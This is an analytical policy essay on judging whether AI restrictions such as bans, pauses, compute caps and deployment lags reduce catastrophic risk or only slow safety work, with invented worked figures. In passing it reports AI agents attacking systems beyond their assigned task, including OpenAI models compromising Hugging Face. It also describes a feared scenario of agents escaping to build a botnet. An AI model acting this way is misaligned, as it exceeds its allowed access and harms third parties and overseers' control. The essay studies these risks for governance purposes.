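# Does an AI restriction reduce risk or only slow safety work? How to evaluate its marginal effect

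## What it means for a restriction to reduce a risk

An AI restriction is a rule, order or binding commitment that limits building, training, using, releasing or exporting AI systems, or limits their inputs, such as specialised chips. Supporters expect restrictions to make an AI-caused catastrophe less likely. Many opponents also worry about catastrophe but object that a given rule would hinder the people working to prevent one while less careful developers carry on. Both sides can be right about different rules, or about different parts of the same rule.

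A restriction reduces a risk if the risk is lower with it than without it, given how everyone else would respond in each case. The difference is the restriction's marginal effect. It is hard to estimate mostly because those responses are hard to predict. A developer barred from training a model in one country may train it in another, a rival may speed up or slow down, and safety researchers may lose a tool they needed. The baseline, the world without the restriction, also has to be forecast, and the choice of baseline can make the same rule look strong or useless.

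### The main kinds of restriction

A ban permanently forbids an activity, while a pause, or moratorium, forbids it temporarily. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw AI "superintelligence" and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). On 7 December 2026, California lawmakers proposed a pause on self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026).

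Other rules slow the activity without banning it, which people in this debate call pacing. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways California's SB 27 would do this. A compute cap would limit the percentage of their computing power that the largest developers could use for research and development on the most advanced ("frontier") models. A deployment lag would make them wait before using a new model to speed up their own AI research. The bill does not yet set the percentage or the length of the wait.

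Testing and disclosure duties restrict developers less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first state law to impose broad safety and transparency requirements on developers of advanced models, according to the National Law Review. AB 1, a bill now before the same legislature, would add "embedded evaluators and actual enforcement" (Mowshowitz 2026, *RTFB*). Embedded evaluators are outside inspectors who work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee.

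Export controls and access limits restrict who may obtain chips or models. The June 2026 export order on two AI models is a recent example. Companies can also restrict themselves. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for handling catastrophic risks, on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). A voluntary policy like this restricts a company only until the company changes it.

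### What a specific risk is

"AI risk" is too broad for anyone to estimate a rule's effect on it. A specific risk has four parts: an actor, a capability, a pathway and a harm. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contains an example. It describes an incident earlier that year in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines. The actor is a group of misaligned agents, and the capability is large-scale cyberattack. The pathway runs from an ordinary assignment through escape to the botnet, and the harm is damage that Amodei says could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

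*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, describes a quite different risk. A group with modest resources follows step-by-step guidance from a capable model to make a pathogen more virulent, synthesise its DNA and spread it as an aerosol.

A rule can do a lot about one of these risks and nothing about the other. Screening DNA orders blocks a step in Abiri's pathway but does nothing about the swarm. A deployment lag slows the arrival of more capable agents but does little about a model that is already on sale and good at biology. We therefore can't say whether a rule reduces risk until we specify the risk. SB 53 does this by covering a "catastrophic risk" only where it is foreseeable and material and where a frontier developer's own handling of a frontier model would materially contribute to the harm.

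### Safety work, and why it is hard to separate

Safety work is research, testing, monitoring and defence that lower the chance or the harm of AI failures and misuse. Capability research is work that makes models more able, whatever its effect on safety. A great deal of work is both. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example. People compare a model's answers, and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers did much to develop the method, which then turned raw language models into products that many people wanted to use.

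Safety work also depends on capable models. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, had no general-purpose system to study and did mostly theory and toy experiments. For the same reason, Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense as late as 2023, when models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong.

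Lawmakers still have to draw a line between safety work and other development. Under SB 27, large developers would publish monthly reports that divide their computing power between risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The deployment lag has a similar exception, which would let a company run the new model for safety and security during the wait. A company would have to classify an experiment that serves both safety and development as one or the other, and a company near its cap would have a strong incentive to call it safety. Lifland and colleagues, who support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors, concede that developers could game its measure of computing power because each may choose its own counting method.

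### The two opposed claims

A restriction could reduce risk directly, by limiting how many developers do the dangerous thing, and indirectly, by slowing progress so that safety work has time to catch up. Most advocates of pacing rely on the indirect effect. Amodei argues that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026 because AI now helps build its successors, and that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk of serious failure. Lifland and colleagues hope to gain about a year from SB 27, a figure they call quite optimistic.

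Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, holds that the stakes of over-regulation are minuscule next to those of under-regulation, and that a badly designed rule will usually just slow AI by accident, which is a mild error. This is persuasive for rules that only deprive the world of some benefits for a while. It does not address rules that raise the risk they target, and the opposing claim is that such rules exist.

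Anthropic makes that claim in its scaling policy. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others went ahead without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic gives this as its reason for no longer promising to bring its own models' risk down to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors do. The company has a commercial interest in the conclusion and says the situation has not yet arisen, so the argument needs checking against cases, but the mechanism is plausible.

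*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that when regulators target particular applications or technical features, risk migrates from regulated to unregulated domains, from visible to opaque actors, and from centralised to decentralised infrastructure. On this account, harm falls in the areas regulators monitor while rising in areas that nobody monitors. The argument is useful for deciding where to look for displaced harm, but it does not establish how much harm moves in a given case, and that amount can determine whether a restriction reduces risk overall.

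Even Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, opposes a permanent, unilateral ban. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he says he would accept a temporary pause, even one of several years, but he considers such a ban too broad and certain to leave the United States behind.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving describes a pause in which a company stops capability research, moves those researchers to alignment and product work, and resumes training if its pause does not lead others to pause. He objects that critics attack a cruder version, in which the company stops and its staff go home. Irving's version would answer much of the complaint about lost safety research. But a company may not be able to judge its rivals' behaviour well enough to know when to resume, and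 Irving admits that companies seldom act on such evidence.

Abiri disputes the premise that moving faster makes a country more secure. According to figures Abiri cites, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so a lead won by dropping safeguards would not last. This is a good argument against deregulating to win a race, but a weaker one for any particular restriction, because when capabilities spread this quickly, a developer the rule doesn't reach can soon do what the rule suppressed.

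The same person can accept the first claim about one restriction and the second about another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei backs legal speed limits on AI development but calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

### An accounting for both claims

A single line of arithmetic has room for everything the two sides assert:

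net risk reduction = R × a × c × (1 − L × m) − S + T

The values in the last column below are invented. They describe no real rule.

| Term | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| R | baseline risk: the chance of the named harm, over a stated period, without the rule | 1% |
| a | share of that risk carried by the restricted activity | 0.4 |
| c | coverage: share of the risky activity that the rule legally reaches and that changes in response | 0.75 |
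| L | leakage rate: fraction of the suppressed activity that reappears elsewhere | 0.5 |
| m | danger of the displaced activity relative to the original | 1.2 |
| S | risk added by lost safety work | 0.05 percentage points |
| T | risk removed by safety work done in the time gained | 0 |

The restricted activity accounts for 0.40 percentage points of a 1% risk, and the rule suppresses three quarters of that activity, which removes 0.30 points. Half of the suppressed activity then resumes with another actor, in another place or in another form, and is 1.2 times as dangerous as before, which adds back 0.18 points. Lost safety work adds another 0.05, so the net reduction is 0.07 points and the risk falls from 1% to 0.93%. Counting only the suppressed activity would overstate the reduction by a factor of more than four.

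Now suppose the displaced activity is twice as dangerous as the original (m = 2), perhaps because it has moved to developers who test less. It then adds back all the risk the rule removed. Because safety work is also lost, the rule raises overall risk by 0.05 points.

The rule's net effect is zero when the part of the first term that survives displacement equals S. With these numbers, that happens at L × m = 0.83, which at a leakage rate of one half means displaced activity is about 1.67 times as dangerous. More generally, a rule reduces risk when L × m is smaller than 1 − (S − T) / (R × a × c). If the rule covers only a small part of the risk, as in the complaint about binding only the careful, the denominator is small and a small loss of safety work is enough to make the rule harmful. For example, if coverage falls to 0.25 and the other original values stay the same, the rule suppresses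 0.10 points of risk, displaced activity adds back 0.06, and the same 0.05 of lost safety work produces a net increase of 0.01 points.

A rule that fails on every other term can still reduce risk through T. In the example with m = 2, it does so if the time gained adds more than 0.05 points of protection. Amodei and Lifland et al. expect most of the benefit to come through T, so a finding that the rule gains no time would refute them, but evidence about leakage alone would not.

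### Where the terms interact

The formula is a checklist of terms. It treats each as a separate number, and in reality they move together.

The clearest link is between leakage (L) and time gained (T). If a rival keeps going at full speed, it will build the dangerous model by the original date, and safety researchers will have gained little time. A high L therefore tends to reduce T, so the damage is greater than the first bracket alone shows. This is one reason Amodei's plan moves from one company's commitments to coordination among companies and then governments.

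Lost safety work also tends to rise with coverage, because a broader rule catches more safety teams. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an attack on the Sanders–Casar bill in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that AI already in use has the traits the bill would outlaw. If so, the bill covers a very wide range of AI, including the models that safety researchers now study. Drafters can weaken this link. SB 27 has an exception for safety and security, which keeps S down, and it would also let a state agency set a minimum amount of computing power for safety, which could raise T.

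An analyst has to count each effect only once, even if it could go under more than one heading. SB 27's cap and lag apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations). Lifland and colleagues fear that companies will do their AI research with smaller models instead. An analyst could call this low coverage, because the research never really changed, or leakage, because it moved to exempt models. Counting it under both c and L would make the bill look worse than it is.

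Evaluating a rule also requires a separate calculation for each risk it affects, because the rule may reduce one risk and increase another. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (2026), Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought weighs the risk of losing control of AI against the risk of losing the lead in it. Parrack concludes that the United States can slow down and keep its lead, because its durable advantage is in AI computing power, of which it has about nine times as much as China, while its lead in research is only a few months. Someone who doubts that estimate could accept that slowing down lowers the risk of losing control and still think it raises the risk of losing the lead. Comparing the two results requires a judgement about how bad each harm would be, which the formula does not include. The formula also leaves out the medical and economic benefits that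 a slower schedule delays, so a positive result is only one part of the case for a rule.

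## What would happen without the restriction

Once a rule takes effect, nobody can observe the world without it, so the baseline risk R is always a forecast. People who agree on every fact about an AI model can still estimate R differently, because they disagree about which existing technology to count or what rival developers and legislators would have done without the rule.

### The marginal-risk procedure

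The usual starting point comes from a dispute about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines marginal risk as the risk of deliberate misuse that such models add beyond what closed models or older tools like web search already make possible. The paper gives a six-step procedure for estimating it, adapted from threat modelling in computer security. One of its worked examples is automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software.

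1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. In the example, hackers, small groups or states search for flaws they can exploit.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models. Attackers had long used fuzzing tools, which feed a program malformed inputs until something breaks, and free kits such as Metasploit.
3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders run the same tools on their own code, layer their protections so that one flaw is not enough, and pay outsiders to report bugs.
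4. Look for evidence that open models add risk on top of this. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious users who had succeeded in automating vulnerability detection with one.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to any new risk. Language models had already extended the reach of a popular fuzzing tool, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the assumptions. The example assumes that defenders keep better tools than attackers and that improving models do not dramatically change the balance between them.

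In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk of cyberattacks from open models was low. The assumptions in step 6 look much weaker now. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that, given suitable tools, can discover new software flaws and turn them into working attacks on a range of strongly defended targets without human direction. Astra is a closed model, so it does not directly refute an estimate about open ones. But open-weight models follow closed ones after a lag, so an estimate of R needs a date, and it would be a mistake to use the 2024 paper's "low" as today's baseline for cyberattacks.

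In the other worked example, sexual images of real people made without their consent, open models did add considerable risk. Photoshop and face-swapping tools already existed, and a single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women, but users could adapt open models to depict a particular person and then pass the adapted model to people with no technical skill. Because many of these models run on a phone, Kapoor and colleagues thought it generally infeasible to stop them from spreading, though platforms could still act against the images and against models tailored to make them. A ban on releasing new image models would leave most of this risk in place, since the old models would remain in circulation.

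Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six of them. They concluded that none of these six studies showed by itself that open models had increased the risk to society, but they did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

The procedure compares a world with the model to a world without it. Evaluating a restriction requires the same two worlds, but the baseline is now the world with the unrestricted activity. Suppose a harm has a 0.6% chance of happening without the activity, after existing defences. The activity adds 0.5 percentage points, and new defences remove 0.1. R is then 1%, and the activity's share of it, a, is 0.4.

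Kapoor and colleagues say their framework cannot account for risks nobody has thought of, so an R built this way is probably too low. The framework also provides no way to weigh the risks of a release against its benefits.

### Which AI models belong in the baseline

Step 2 does not specify which technology counts as already existing. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), list several possibilities: human performance on a task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the developer's own previous model, or a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) groups the options into two. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous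 models already available. The paper's review found that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

The choice of baseline matters a great deal when developers release models in a series. Suppose the yearly chance of some attack was 0.2% with 2023 technology, and each of eight successive models adds 0.1 percentage points. A developer that accepts any model adding less than 0.15 points over a post-AI baseline, which includes the risk from models already released, would approve all eight. The risk would then be 1%, five times the original risk. With a pre-AI baseline and the same limit, the developer would reject the second model because it would bring the total increase to 0.2 points.

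With a post-AI baseline, developers also have an incentive to take small steps, because the limit restricts the size of each step but not the number of steps. A developer whose next model would add 0.3 points can instead release three intermediate versions, each of which will pass. If several companies do this at once, every release becomes part of the baseline for the other companies' next releases.

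The right baseline depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to block one model should count the models already available, since blocking it will not remove them. For a rule that governs every future model, R has to include the risk accumulated by the end of the period, because the whole series would arrive without the rule. The rule's effect includes all of that accumulation it prevents. An opponent can make such a rule look useless by considering only its effect on the next model.

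A single company may use both baselines. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model lets a team do what would "otherwise" require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists. A footnote offers a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise", so a rival's release cannot make Anthropic's model look harmless by this test. Elsewhere, the policy lets Anthropic argue that its systems matter less because of what other developers' systems already do.

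### Policies that depend on what competitors do

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. Two of the six have since changed or begun to change their policies. The table gives the position of the other four as of October 2025.

| Company | Wording that looks to other models | Version |
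|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Until February 2026: might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Now: may rely partly on a marginal risk analysis, with extra disclosure and approval | 3.4, July 2026 |
| OpenAI | May adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | April 2025, rewrite under way |
| Google DeepMind | May adjust security levels if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security | September 2025 |
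| Meta | A model is "critical" only if the threat scenario would not occur without that particular model | February 2025 |
| Microsoft | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models | February 2025 |
| Amazon | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models | February 2025 |

The reasoning behind these clauses is that if a dangerous model with weak safeguards is already on the market, strict safeguards on a second one take time and money and may not make anyone appreciably safer. Williams and colleagues grant that this is intuitively reasonable, then list the conditions that would have to hold for total risk to stay the same if the second company relaxed its safeguards.

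The company would first need to know that its rival's model is as capable as its own and has weaker protections. Companies have trouble measuring capability even in their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under stricter protections, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the capability threshold that required them. A rival's safeguards are even harder to judge, because companies keep some of them confidential and others can't be detected from the model's behavior. A company under commercial pressure also has a motive to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its competitor's.

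Suppose the company does get both judgements right. For deliberate misuse, total risk then stays constant only under three further conditions:

- Bad actors know about the rival's model. Many may not, and will use the more famous product.
- They can switch to it easily. This is often true, but someone who relies on a hosted chatbot may struggle to run an open-weight model.
- The two models together are no more useful to an attacker than either alone. Williams and colleagues think this unlikely, because different models have complementary strengths.

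The companies' argument is weaker for accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or worsens users' mental illness, the harm grows with the number of people exposed, and a second careless company exposes more people. The argument is weakest for loss of control. If two models each have a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%, and several escaped systems could interact in ways nobody predicted. So the clauses are most defensible for misuse by well-informed attackers who can choose freely among models, and they make little sense for accidents.

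Standards could erode even if every assessment were accurate. One defector could lead several companies to cut their safeguards at once, or each company could make small reductions that look justified in isolation and go unnoticed as they add up. Both possibilities belong in R. Without a rule, one careless developer can raise the risk both through its own model and by leading other companies to weaken their policies. A legal minimum for safeguards would prevent the second effect even if it did not improve the careful companies' current practice.

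### What the policies contain in 2026

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Williams and colleagues found only a narrow exception in it, for an "extreme emergency". The third version no longer makes the commitment unconditionally. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic no longer commits to withholding potentially unsafe models if someone else has released one first.

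Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December 2026. It allows Anthropic to argue from marginal risk but makes the argument harder to use by attaching duties to it. If Anthropic finds the industry-wide risk high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is relatively small, it must publish how its capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison influenced its decision, and what it did to push for regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the board, must all approve. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms.

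Two other commitments would make Anthropic more cautious. If it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay as needed to match their safety. Neither commitment covers a close race in which one capable competitor is careless. In that situation, which is arguably the most likely, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

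These commitments may already apply. "Highly capable" means past Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, and one way to pass it is for the rate of AI progress to double, plausibly in large part because of automation. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic says it has met the threshold, based on the models it expects and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic's documentation for its newest released model, dated the day before, says that this model does not meet it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an outside evaluation that drew on non-public data, found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the early-warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Whether Anthropic must delay anything now depends mostly on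 what it believes about its rivals.

OpenAI's clause is more explicit and has more conditions. Before relaxing its safeguards, OpenAI says it would rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer. The last condition slows a race to the bottom but doesn't prevent one, because a company can keep lowering its safeguards while staying slightly more protective than a competitor whose standards keep falling. The clause is part of an April 2025 framework that OpenAI was still applying to Astra in September 2026. A revision of the framework had begun by then, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August, so an evaluation that depends on the clause should account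 for the possibility that it might be removed.

### Does marginal risk excuse everyone?

Critics object to letting a developer subtract other people's risk from its own. If every company can justify its own risk by citing that of its competitors, all of them can proceed and no one is responsible for the total risk. Other industries rarely accept this reasoning. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They do find similar reasoning in biosecurity research, where one more laboratory working with a virus that many already study may count as a small added risk, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

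They also describe a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts would still hold every owner liable. Meta's definition of a critical model has the same problem. If two equally capable models could each enable an attack, removing only one would not prevent it, so neither is critical under the definition.

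Defenders of the concept reply that many people at safety-minded AI companies do not justify their work by saying it adds only a little risk. These people think their participation improves the odds of a good outcome, through better safeguards or influence over policy. That claim about benefits needs its own evidence. Defenders also point out that the risk added by one developer can be small. A critic might divide the total risk among the handful of leading developers and conclude that each adds between a tenth and a third of it, but this overstates what each one adds when the others would have caused the same harm anyway.

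If a single project were, say, 80% likely to kill everyone, including its own staff, its developer would have reason to stop whatever the others did, and would mainly need assurance that they would stop too. At lower risks, a developer may gain by continuing even when every developer would be better off if they all stopped. A restriction is easier to make work in the first case, where verification may be enough, than in the second, where it must also penalise cheating.

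The replies correctly describe what one company can achieve alone, but they do not apply to a rule that binds many companies. Anthropic's policy defines a marginal risk analysis as one that keeps in mind "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Those risks may well be unavoidable for a company acting alone. A legislature can change them, and that is often the purpose of the law.

### Ten projects

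Suppose ten AI projects each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The probability that all ten avoid it is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the total risk is 65.1%. With nine projects the risk is 61.3%, so the tenth adds only about 3.9 points. The same is true of each of the ten, so every developer can correctly say that its own withdrawal would barely reduce the total risk. These ten contributions sum to only 39 points. The other 26 points are the probability that two or more projects cause a catastrophe, in which case removing any one project would still leave at least one catastrophe.

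| Projects the rule stops | Remaining risk | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.1% | 0 |
| 1 | 61.3% | 3.9 |
| 5 | 41.0% | 24.2 |
| 9 | 10.0% | 55.1 |
| 10 | 0% | 65.1 |

A rule that stops all ten removes 65.1 points, while multiplying one firm's marginal effect by ten gives little more than half of that. The right comparison is the joint counterfactual, which covers all the firms the rule binds, with and without the rule. The individual counterfactual, in which one firm changes and the rest carry on, suits a company deciding whether to pause voluntarily. OpenAI, like Amodei, favours slowing AI development jointly. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action among leading developers together with government intervention. A company can consistently believe that stopping alone would achieve little but that a rule for everyone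 would achieve a lot.

Each additional project that stops also removes more risk than the one before, from 3.9 points for the first to 10 for the last. A rule that stops half the projects removes only 37% of the risk, so multiplying R by a and c would overstate its effect. When the individual risks are this large, it is better to calculate the reduction for all covered firms together and use that number in place of R × a × c. The problem nearly disappears when risks are small. Ten projects with a 0.1% chance each produce a total risk of 0.996%, and the tenth adds 0.099 points, almost exactly a tenth of the total.

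Few rules stop projects outright. Amodei argues that the risk of disaster depends on how developers train, test and monitor their systems, so AI development is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. This objection is fair, and the example can account for it by letting a rule change each project's risk. If a testing rule halved that risk from 10% to 5%, the total would fall from 65.1% to 40.1%, about as much as if five of the ten projects stopped. If the same rule applied to one company, the total would fall by 1.9 percentage points.

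The least realistic assumption in the example is that projects fail independently. Developers use similar methods, so if a technique for controlling AI fails at one company, it may well fail at the others. In the extreme case, all ten projects share one possible flaw and either all fail or none does. The total risk is then 10% whether one project goes ahead or all ten do. Only a rule that covers all ten, or one that leads to a repair of the flaw, would reduce it.

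A mixture of shared and independent risk is more plausible. Say there is a 5% chance of a shared flaw, with enough independent risk on top to keep each project at 10%. The total is then 44.7%, and the tenth project adds 3.1 points. Both numbers are lower than they would be if the risks were fully independent, but the 5% from the shared flaw remains until the last project stops or somebody fixes the flaw. Correlation therefore makes a restriction that covers only some projects less effective, and it raises the value of safety work that every developer can use.

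The danger may also depend only on whichever project first reaches some decisive capability. If each project has the same 10% chance of getting it wrong, the total risk is 10% however many take part, and reducing the number of projects helps only if it makes the winner more careful. Reasonable people disagree about which of these models fits AI. An evaluation should name the one it uses, since the estimated effect of stopping nine projects ranges from zero to 55 percentage points depending on the model.

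### The policies that would exist anyway

Without a given restriction, other rules and voluntary restraint would still limit what AI companies do. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A law imposing the same pause on Anthropic the next day would not have changed its releases at first. The law would begin to matter when Anthropic wanted to resume. If it also covered companies that had not paused, it would affect them from the start.

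R therefore includes how long voluntary measures would last. Anthropic's retreat from its 2023 commitment suggests that companies revise even prominent promises when competition changes. Measures may also erode because they use computing power. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power, which a company under pressure might decide to save. Voluntary measures can also tighten. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes new urgency in the company's work on safeguards partly to an incident in which OpenAI's models had compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

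The baseline should also include existing law. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices meet California's transparency law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) says that some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements. A new statute that repeated those requirements would add little, and making the extra practices compulsory would mostly guard against OpenAI dropping them. The effects of law and voluntary measures are hard to separate because each influences the other. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for the California and EU rules.

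Legislators' response to an accident is the hardest part to forecast. One way to include it is to average over several possible futures. The figures below are invented.

| Future without the rule | Chance of this future | Risk of the named harm | Contribution to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies keep their voluntary measures | 50% | 0.8% | 0.40 points |
| Voluntary measures lapse | 30% | 1.4% | 0.42 points |
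| A smaller accident leads to a harsher rule | 20% | 0.5% | 0.10 points |

R is 0.92%. If the proposed rule would lower the risk to 0.7%, it would remove 0.22 percentage points. An advocate who assumed that the voluntary measures would lapse would claim a reduction of 0.7 points, more than three times as much. An opponent who assumed they would hold would find a reduction of only 0.1 points.

The 0.7% must average over what could happen under the rule, including later legislation. A modest rule may satisfy legislators and make a stronger one less likely, or it may create an agency with the staff and information to write a better one. Preventing a small accident could also keep legislators from passing a harsher rule that would have prevented a larger accident. This is a poor reason to allow accidents, since their victims count too, but it means that a rule's effect on the worst outcomes can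 be smaller than its effect on the incidents people see.

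## How much of the risk the restricted activity carries

In the formula, a is the share of the baseline risk R that the restricted activity carries. For most AI risks, estimates of a are close to guesswork. Biological misuse is a partial exception, because researchers have run a large laboratory trial, surveyed experts more than once and built a model that connects laboratory success to epidemics. Much of this work measures uplift, the increase in a person's success at a harmful or risky task when they have access to an AI system rather than only other tools.

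Here a is the share of the risk that would disappear if AI gave attackers no help. An attacker who consults a chatbot but would have succeeded with textbooks and videos therefore adds nothing to a.

### Risk chains

A deliberate epidemic requires someone to intend it, know what to make, obtain the materials, have the laboratory skill to make it, and release it in a way that starts an outbreak. The risk is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded. Halving any one of these chances halves the risk, and reducing any one to zero eliminates it.

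Language models mainly affect attackers' knowledge and skill. A restriction on models can at best return both to where they would be without AI, so the risk that would exist without AI remains. A rule about materials can reduce that risk too. For example, if companies that make DNA to order must check their customers and orders, the checks can also stop attackers who have never used a language model.

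Righetti (2025) explains in the GovAI report *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* that the links are not independent. Anyone who gets through the difficult laboratory stage is probably unusually capable or persistent, and therefore more likely than average to get through the later stages. Multiplying average success rates would make those later barriers look stronger than they are. Intent also depends on difficulty, since more people may try something once they believe they could do it. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed described the existing defences as layers with holes in them. No single layer stops every attempt, and removing two can raise the risk by much more than the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

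Evidence about one link therefore can't settle the size of a. In 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a sceptical review of the research to date, found that existing studies were at an early stage and called for analysis of the whole chain. Most of the evidence since then still concerns knowledge and skill, but it is much better.

### What experts expect restrictions to do

No AI-assisted epidemics are on record, so analysts estimate the risk through expert elicitation, a structured way of turning specialists' judgement into probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a common format called IDEA, for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts study the evidence, compare their reasoning and give a best guess with a range around it, and the organisers combine the answers. To estimate a restriction's effect, the organisers ask the experts to estimate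 the same risk with and without the restriction.

The largest study of this kind in biology is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. The median expert estimate was 0.3%.

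The organisers then described thirteen capabilities that language models might gain. One was matching the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark* explains that this test measures how well a model can troubleshoot complex laboratory protocols. Assuming that a model did this by early 2026, the median expert raised the forecast from 0.3% to 1.5%. Several other capabilities led to similar increases, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

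The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus, and at 0.4% in a second scenario that added measures for AI companies and DNA suppliers. In these estimates, AI added 0.95 percentage points to the original 0.3%, and the measures removed 0.85 points, or about 89% of the increase.

A restriction on models can't account for all of that 89%, because the figure covers a package of two kinds of measures. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, describes both. AI companies would keep the most advanced models' parameters private and add protections against jailbreaking, the use of tricks to get a model past its safeguards. DNA suppliers in major economies would be legally required to screen customers and orders. Legislators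 could require this screening without regulating AI, and GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* urges the US Congress to do so. The summary doesn't give a separate figure for either half of the package.

The joint figure is compatible with very different splits between the model measures and DNA screening. If the two act independently and are equally strong, each lets through about 32% of the added risk, since 0.32 × 0.32 is roughly the 10.5% that remains. The model measures would then remove 0.64 percentage points alone, but only 0.21 if DNA screening were already law. But the model measures might instead be weak and let through 90% of the added risk, while screening lets through about 12%. The joint result would be the same, but the model measures would remove less than 0.1 points alone and about 0.01 once screening exists. The joint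 figure therefore doesn't justify an advocate in crediting a rule on models with the fall from 1.25% to 0.4%.

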